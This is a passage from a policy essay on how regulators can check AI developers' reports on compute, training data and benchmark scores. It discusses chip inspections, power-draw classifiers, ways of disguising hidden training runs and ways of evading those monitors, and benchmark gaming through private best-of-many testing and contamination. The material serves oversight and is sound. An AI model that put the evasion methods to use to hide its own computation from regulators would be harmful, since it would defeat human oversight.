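Keeping reports confidential does not make companies look for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not searching. AISI's alert led staff to one malicious submission, and they found the rest by going through every run. Regulators should therefore require developers to keep their agents' logs, search them regularly, and state with each report how much they searched. Regulators need that last figure because a company that finds five incidents in all its logs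 may well be safer than one that finds two in a tenth of them.

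## Checking reported computing power

Computing power is probably the easiest reported figure to check. A developer can't train a large model without chips, buildings and electricity, and it usually buys or rents at least some of these from other companies. An examiner can start with an afternoon of arithmetic and move on to more demanding checks if the numbers don't fit or a lot depends on them.

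| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Size of the error | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two calculations | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours | Whether the developer's own figures agree | About 15% in the example below | The developer |
| Cloud records | Chip-hours billed to each customer | How long the developer used rented chips | Small for hours, larger for operations | The cloud company |
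| Company accounts and chip sales | Spending and purchases | How many chips a company could own | Large, because prices vary and buyers rent chips out | Chip sellers, or nobody if the accounts are public |
| Satellite images and permits | Cooling equipment, generators | A site's power and rough number of chips | Power within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time | Nobody at the site |
| Chip location | The time a chip takes to answer a trusted server | The greatest distance the chip can be from that server | Up to 100 km for each millisecond of delay | The chipmaker and the chip's owner |
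| Electrical measurements | Current or power drawn by the chips | Whether the chips are training a model | Small on single chips, unknown on large clusters | The site's operator, for access |
| Snapshots and recomputation | Weights saved by the chips, full training records | Whether a training run happened as reported | Unknown, because nobody has built the whole system | Developers and chipmakers |

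### Comparing two calculations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is an old model, but Meta published enough about it to calculate its training compute in both ways described earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reported.

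The second calculation starts from the hardware. The model card from Meta puts the training time at 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, made by NVIDIA. NVIDIA gives that chip a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and Meta achieved a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the total is

30.84 million × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16% higher than the first result. Most of the gap probably comes from work that the usual rule leaves out.

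The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. In a benchmarking guide for this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives. Adding 9% brings the first estimate to 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

After the main stage, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens in longer passages. If these came on top of the 15.6 trillion, as the paper's overview suggests, they add 2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule. Attention also takes more computation in longer passages. It would have added nearly 3 × 10^24 more if Meta had used the longest passages throughout, but Meta lengthened them in six steps, so the actual addition was smaller. The fuller count is therefore between 4.3 and 4.6 × 10^25.

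The hardware estimate is uncertain too. Utilisation of 38% gives 4.2 × 10^25 operations, and 43% gives 4.7 × 10^25. Meta had 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, although more than 90% of the time went to useful training. If the chip-hours include the lost time, the estimate at 40% utilisation falls by up to a tenth, to as low as about 4.0 × 10^25.

An examiner could reasonably accept Meta's figure after this, but the rule seems to have left out about 15% of the computation. An omission of that size would matter near a threshold. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. Regulators could avoid the problem by prescribing a fuller count. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on an open model of the same name, includes a short script that counts all the major operations and puts the 70-billion-parameter version at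 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two calculations are not fully independent, because engineers work out utilisation by dividing the model's operations by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. A developer that understated the size of its model could understate its utilisation to match, and the two totals would still agree. The examiner should therefore get the chip-hours from a source other than the developer if possible. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its cloud company's invoices show 9 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. Those figures imply a utilisation of about 25%. The report could still be accurate, since some companies use their chips inefficiently, but Meta achieved about 40% in 2024, so the examiner should ask for the logs.

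Developers calculate some reported figures from others, so those figures can't serve as independent checks. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives chip-hours and carbon emissions for three sizes of the model. If every chip drew its full 700 watts for the stated hours, the emissions for each size come to about 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity. Because this ratio is about the same for all three, Meta almost certainly calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, and an error in the hours would also make the emissions wrong.

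### Evidence from outside the company

Even when a developer owns its chips, outsiders can estimate how many a site holds, because large data centres are hard to hide.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation looks for AI data centres in news, company announcements and older databases, and then buys satellite images of the sites. Its researchers check the images for backup generators, an electrical substation and rows of cooling units with large fans, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often add detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally needs a permit for them, and the application may list how many there are and how much power each supplies.

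The cooling equipment gives the main estimate. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site can't run more chips than it can cool. Epoch AI has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. It then calculates:

- computing power supply (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / allowance for heat from other equipment
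- number of chips = computing power supply / power per chip, including its share of the server and network

At a Google site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The capacity in a permit was almost exactly the same.

The method is usually less accurate than that. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the other figures it could find, though it had tuned the model partly on those figures. Its analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power supply is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Using several sources helps. Six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

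Misidentifying the type of cooling can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was implausible for the building's size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside. Researchers also usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%, so a developer could easily have chips at sites that aren't in it.

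Trackers can disagree even about the most prominent sites. According to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sensibly treats satellite images as one kind of evidence to combine with permits and company statements.

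Once an examiner knows a site's power, they can calculate an upper bound on its training compute. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. The site then has room for about 71,000 chips. If each has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation for 30 days, the total is

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.6 million seconds = 7 × 10^25 FLOP

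If the power figure is off by a factor of 1.4, the bound could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and the top of that range is California's threshold. The number format matters even more. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would double the bound. Newer chips also do more operations per watt, so an examiner who wants a safe upper bound should assume the most efficient chips on sale.

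This bound can support a small developer's claim that it stayed under a threshold. On the same assumptions, a developer with 5 MW could do about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so its statement that it stayed under 10^26 is credible if it has no other chips. The 100 MW site could pass the European threshold in four days, but the bound can't show whether it did, so it is of almost no use for checking a large developer.

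Company accounts give another rough bound. Epoch AI assumes that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, so $2.6 billion would buy roughly 100 MW of equipment. If a company reports chips worth far less than it has spent, an examiner should ask where the rest are. Chip sellers could supply exact numbers, since few companies make leading chips, but the buyer is often a cloud company that rents the chips to several developers.

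Electricity meters also show when a site is working. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips pause or restart together during training, a data centre's consumption can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A power company might notice such a swing and infer that a large job was probably running there, but it would not learn what the job was for.

### Saved snapshots and recomputation

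None of this evidence proves what the chips computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would, even if a government were trying to cheat. (Chinchilla is an earlier language model.) It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the piece of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner keeps the copy. The chip saves a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce.
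2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of every chip the company owns, confirms their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The two sides then check the record together, by a method that keeps the data and weights secret from the inspector.

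Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, and even a faithful repeat might not match exactly because of small differences between chips. Shavit therefore builds on earlier research into checking a training record without repeating the whole run.

The inspector doesn't need to look at many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips like the H100 and secretly uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. To finish in 30 days, even at peak speed, it needs at least 3.8% of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one that month. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and

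chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − 0.036)^n

where n is the number of chips inspected. With 63 inspections a month the chance is 90%. Shavit extended this to a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of this size anywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

A snapshot taken before a run crosses the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. A regulator can compensate by setting the scheme's limit at half the legal limit.

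Shavit presents this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Chipmakers would have to install the logging software, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Scientists also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and a chip cannot easily detect which kind of job it is running. Until someone solves that problem, some chips would have to be exempt. A company could also evade the sampling by owning chips that are missing from the register, so the scheme depends on tracking chips from the factory.

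Others have since developed parts of the idea. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a fine-tuning customer have randomly chosen pieces of the computation repeated inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the weights. The system uses the enclaves in ordinary processors, where training a large model would be impractical. Checking a frontier training run would be a much bigger job, but the system shows that recomputation doesn't have to reveal a company's secrets.

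### Signed records and chip location

A chip with the right hardware can sign a record of the software it is running, using a key that its owner can't easily extract. A regulator could then trust the record without trusting the company that sent it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers NVIDIA's version of this feature, for the H100, the most relevant because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. But the paper says that current versions don't yet support jobs spread over several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. It also says that signed records still need research before a regulator could rely on them.

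Another proposal is to monitor the network rather than the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre with 100,000 chips or more. The regulator could later check those hashes against the data the developer declared. The device wouldn't stop an undeclared training run, but would make the finished model harder to get out of the building unnoticed. Someone would still have to make sure that the site had no hidden connections.

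Checking a chip's location is much closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but no one can speed up the signal to make it look closer.

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require some way of tracking exported chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept timed messages, site audits or regular certification by an American company. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), the Act was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. In November the Senate was still considering it. The Semiconductor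 Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed Foster's account.

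Location checks would help build the register of chips that Shavit's inspections need. They would also show whether a company had moved chips to an undeclared site, but they can't show what a chip is doing.

### Recognising what a chip is doing

Researchers have made good progress, at least in the laboratory, on classifying computing workloads since Reuel and colleagues called it an open problem in 2025.

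In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature, to detect hidden training. They collected more than 1,400 records totalling over 100 hours, including 59 training jobs that they had disguised as something else. Their classifier was right about 98% of the time across different kinds of disguise, but it caught the hardest kind only 43% of the time. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

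An outside sensor avoids this weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier used only the current to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, and it was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws current in a distinctive way when it updates the weights.

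They then tried four ways of disguising training. For three of them, the improved classifier caught at least 99% of samples, even though it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would make training cost more.

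A classifier trained on known disguises may miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), an inspector instead records the chip doing its permitted work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

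The method depends on the quality of the first recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor usually raises alarms constantly, which makes the mistake obvious. But some faulty recordings cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any warning, and an operator could try to create one deliberately. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training and checking whether it reacts, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every fault.

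These experiments used single chips, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. The false alarm rate would also be a serious problem in a large data centre. One alarm is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, but if 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They would need to combine the signals from many chips. This ought to be possible because the chips in a large training run work in step, but nobody seems to have tested it yet. Gargiulo and Kulp add that an authority would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

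*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes a method meant to avoid both probes and trusted chip software. It gives the chip test calculations and measures how long they take and how much memory they use. The results are statistical signs that a chip is busy, so they might support other evidence but would be weak on their own.

Measuring *how much* a chip has computed is harder than recognising the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a perfect electricity meter would fail to rule out. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the type of numbers, the data and the chip's settings, and the operator controls all of these. Roughly,

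hidden operations ≤ energy that the declared work can't account for with certainty / least energy a hidden operation could use

provided that the chips have enough spare time. From measurements on NVIDIA's older A100 chips, they calculated a worst case of 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, meaning that the meter alone rules out almost nothing. (The value can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster number format.) In an actual test they managed to hide at least 41% of capacity. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

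At a large site, even 5.9% is a lot of computation. The 100 MW site in the earlier example could perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 30 days at peak speed, and 5.9% of that is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. If the same percentage holds for newer chips, a regulator with a perfect meter and all the extra regulatory powers in the study still couldn't rule out one hidden run of that size each month.

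### Why the division of compute is harder to check

Outsiders can check a company's total computing capacity fairly well because chips, buildings and power contracts leave records with other companies. Hardly any such records show how the company divides that capacity. The same chips can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, and Epoch AI notes that companies may use one site for experiments, training and deployment. Even after a perfect analysis of a building, Epoch's researchers sometimes don't know who uses it or how much of it each company has.

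California's proposed SB 27 would make developers report how they split their computing power among different uses, and workload classification would only partly help officials check those reports. A probe may show that a chip is running a finished model, but the model could be answering a customer, writing training data or working as an agent on the company's own research. A safety experiment and an experiment to make a model more capable may also produce identical readings at the power cable. These uses differ in purpose, which officials can learn only from people and documents inside the company.

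An examiner has to start with the records of the company's job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to teams, and check them against outside evidence. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 73 million chip-hours in a month. It reports 30 million for serving customers, 39 million for research and development, and 4 million for safety. The three figures add up to the known total, so the company hasn't left out a cluster.

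The examiner can then test the customer figure against invoices. If the model uses 200 billion parameters per token, each token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations. At 20% utilisation, 30 million chip-hours would process

30 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.20 / (4 × 10^11) = 54 trillion tokens

If the invoices show only 18 trillion, the company may have counted research as customer service, or its chips may have been idle most of the time, since utilisation in serving varies a lot. This check can find only large discrepancies. Separating safety research from other research is harder, because no customer or supplier has a matching record. An examiner can only sample jobs, read their code and question the people who ran them.

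Checking the total does at least prevent one way of manipulating the shares. A company that used 40 million of its 73 million chip-hours for research would have a research share of 55%. If it could claim a total of 100 million, that share would appear to be 40%, below a 50% cap. Satellite images and purchase records would make such an exaggeration risky.

### When better training methods need less compute

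All these checks become less informative as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. By Shavit's figures, catching a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at a company with 100,000 chips takes about 60 chip inspections a year, while catching one of 10^25 FLOP takes about 770. If better methods let a developer get the same abilities from the smaller run, inspectors would need about thirteen times as many inspections to find an equally dangerous model. Faster chips also increase the number of inspections needed, because each run then uses fewer chips.

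Shavit answers that the most concerning models will probably be at the frontier and should remain large enough to detect. That seems right for the first model with a new ability, but the argument is weaker for companies that reproduce the ability two years later. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that first took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 5.6 × 10^24 after two years. A model trained with that much compute would fall below the European threshold, even if its developer reported the figure accurately and an inspector confirmed it.

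## Checking claims about training data and model performance

A developer can copy and delete training data without anyone outside noticing, whereas using computing power leaves records with other companies, such as invoices and electricity bills. Test scores are easier to check than training data because outsiders can often repeat the test, but two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model.

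### The EU's two descriptions of training data

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. Under the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. The summary can show a novelist that a company scraped a certain website, but usually not whether it used a particular book.

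The AI Office can request fuller documentation of where the data came from and how the provider selected, cleaned and filtered it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) says companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep every version of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. An examiner could therefore compare what a company wrote at launch with what it wrote after being sued.

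Kyrychenko and colleagues criticise the EU for having no system that monitors copyright compliance as it happens. Enforcement starts only after someone complains. The same gap affects safety. When a developer says it has removed instructions for making nerve agents from its training data, no official has observed the filtering.

An examiner could rerun the filter on a random sample of the stored data. If 1% of the documents should have been removed but weren't, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Nerve agent instructions would be far rarer. If they made up one document in a million, the examiner would need a sample of about three million documents for the same chance, and software would have to read them. The check also works only if the stored data is the data the model was trained on.

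### Looking for traces in a finished model

A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text from outside it. Membership inference tests use this difference to estimate whether a particular document was in the training data. Researchers often measure a test's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random one that was not in the training data, a measure on which random guessing scores 50%.

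Min-K% Prob, a method published in 2023 for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, scored about 72% on Wikipedia pages. But the researchers had compared old pages with pages about events after the models' training, so a test could do well just by distinguishing old from new. In 2024, Duan and colleagues removed most of this advantage by taking both the training documents and the comparison documents from the same collection. They tried five methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and most did barely better than guessing.

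Even a much better test would produce many false accusations if few of the documents checked were in the training data. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. A test that catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 30 documents correctly and 99 wrongly.

Long passages that a model reproduces word for word are much stronger evidence that it was trained on them. Publishers can also set traps. A publisher writes 100 random versions of a meaningless sentence, picks one at random and hides it on its website. If a later model was not trained on the hidden version, there is only a 1% chance that it will assign that version the highest probability of the 100. The publisher needs access to the model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold, and a developer's filters may delete the meaningless sentence before training. The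 publisher learns very little from a negative result.

### Proving that a training record matches a model

Shavit's inspection scheme needs a way to check a training record without repeating the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offer a partial solution. The developer gives the examiner its data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The examiner then looks for signs that the model learned from this data at the stated times, using the quantity

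memorisation of a text = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on that text

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest run, memorisation of a batch of text jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on it, then gradually fades. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern, and the examiner needs only about 1% of the data to see it.

A dishonest developer might try to find a second, harmless dataset that could have produced the same model. To prevent this, the protocol requires the developer to hash the whole dataset and use the hash to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

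These tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the examiner repeats it and compares the resulting weights, which takes more computation.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every thousand steps. The tests exposed a record made by joining two different training runs, and another with artificial checkpoints. They also detected when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Secretly added data was harder to find, because the examiner can't test for a text they don't know about. When the researchers added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the memorisation test missed it, but the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating that stretch confirmed the addition.

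The method would still miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places, so it can't find one pirated book or one weapons manual. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the data from those attempts in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training. Llama 3.1 405B trained on almost 1,800 times as many tokens as the GPT-2 model, so the method still needs to be tested at that scale.

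Later work has made it easier to repeat parts of the training on different chips. In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues recorded how the original chip rounded some numbers and used that record to reproduce GPT-2 training exactly on three types of NVIDIA chip. The secure enclaves described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* could keep the data secret during the rerun. For now, a regulator could use these methods to check a claim about the bulk of a dataset, such as its size, if the developer prepared for the check before training began.

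### One model with two correct scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test. Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

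ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using an earlier version of the model, which scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. The adapted run cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

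The test setup can change which company appears to be ahead. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the setup. It shows 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads with 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The results page also makes progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's entry rises from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but only the July score came from the standard setup. On that setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

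OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in the summer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need one setup for everyone. A regulator needs both scores. The standard score is better for comparing companies, while the adapted one is closer to what the model can do for a customer or an attacker. If a law requires extra safeguards above a certain level of ability, officials should use the higher score.

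### The minimum record for a test score

An official can't check or interpret a score without some basic information about how the tester obtained it.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on | The company may have tested a different version from the one it sells |
| Setup, including tools, memory and reasoning effort | The same model can score 30 points higher or lower |
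| Number of attempts per question, and how the tester chose the final answer | More attempts raise the score |
| Spending or computing per question | A very expensive result may not reflect ordinary use |
| Results left out, with reasons | The published results may be the best of many |

The number of attempts can affect a test result as much as the model does. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and someone can recognise a correct solution, five independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% chance of success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on an earlier version of the ARC-AGI test with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 172 times as much computing power.

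ARC Prize publishes much of this record. It labels the setup in its detailed reports, releases replays of the games and promises to explain why if it omits the result for a level of reasoning effort. But its policy caps spending on the non-public tasks at $10,000 per run, and each of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in its report cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize may have made an exception, which a complete record would include.

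Developers don't always report the results that readers would most like to see. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra highlighted a 99.9% score but gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). There may be an innocent explanation for the omission. A regulator could avoid guessing by requiring developers to list their planned tests in advance and then account for each one.

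### Reporting only the best result

Chatbot Arena is a popular website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. The study found no private models from academic labs.

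To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Eight of the 13 researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the site.

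The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose among results benefits from this random error.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. The paper's summary of its simulation says testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but the main text says testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

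The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check, since their margins of error of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard errors too high, or roughly 20 points. This is above Arena's estimate, probably because Arena assumed more votes, but well below 50 or 100. Votes cast after release would remove this error, but not the benefit of choosing the version that best suits the site's voters, who may prefer a friendly tone to a correct answer.

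Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, but the version on the site may have been one Meta had optimised for conversation rather than the one it released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Companies that launch a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired.

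Companies can still test several versions privately, and Arena sends those results only to them. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. The new rules deal fairly well with random error, but the public still can't see how many versions a company tried.

### Sampling error

Some disputes over scores disappear once someone calculates the margin of error. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set of similar tasks, the 95% margin is

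1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 points

so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A law that required extra safeguards at 85% couldn't rely on this result. The margin would fall below 5 points with about 250 questions and to 2 points with about 1,500. If the questions come in groups, such as ten about the same passage, the real margin is larger.

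Many published rankings don't account for statistical uncertainty. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models using fixed sets of questions. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to show that it was better. The typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error.

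Yang and Chen also calculated how much larger a lead must be if the company secretly chose the best of several versions. The extra lead depends on how similar the versions are, because near-identical ones tend to get the same questions wrong and give the company less to choose from. In their main example, choosing among 27 related versions requires the same extra lead as choosing among 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Outsiders don't know how many versions there were or how similar they were, so a regulator would have to ask for both.

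Margins of error also help show whether an independent tester's rerun contradicts a developer's result. Suppose a developer reports 88% and the tester gets 80% on different questions of the same kind. With 100 questions each, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, so the results are compatible. With 1,000 questions each, the margin is about 3 points, so the results conflict and the developer needs to explain the gap. If the model isn't on sale, the tester would first need access from the developer.

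The tester should also run the test several times, because many models give different answers to the same question. ARC Prize uses a single run. On its standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but 17.5% with low reasoning effort. With one run of each, nobody can tell how much of this surprising gap was due to chance.

### Contaminated tests

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, as happened with GPT-4. Rerunning the test won't reveal this contamination, because the model will do just as well the second time. Leaks are hard to prevent because people discuss popular tests online, and developers collect those discussions with the rest of the web.

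Testers can avoid most contamination by writing new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model's training data might have described those flaws, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws discovered in the previous three months.

The alternative is to keep the questions private. ARC Prize has public tasks, "semi-private" tasks that it uses to test commercial models, and fully private tasks for its competition. It has to send the semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and it accepts that some tasks may leak over time. Comparing scores on public and private questions can expose contamination if both sets are equally hard. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize expects the two scores to be within 3 percentage points of each other.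 For ARC-AGI-3, it allows a gap of 15 points, which could hide a good deal of contamination.

Keeping test questions private doesn't help if a model has learned the format of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a Google model that correctly used the test's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what the numbers stood for. It had apparently seen many similar puzzles in training.

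Keeping a test private may also make its scores a worse guide to customers' satisfaction in some cases. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI companies, their customers, investors and a regulator. Making the tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further apart on a few. Many of the simulation's numbers are invented, and it is meant only to generate hypotheses. Still, a regulator with a private test should publish what the test measures and a few sample questions, so that outsiders can judge whether it measures the right thing.

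### Models that recognise a test

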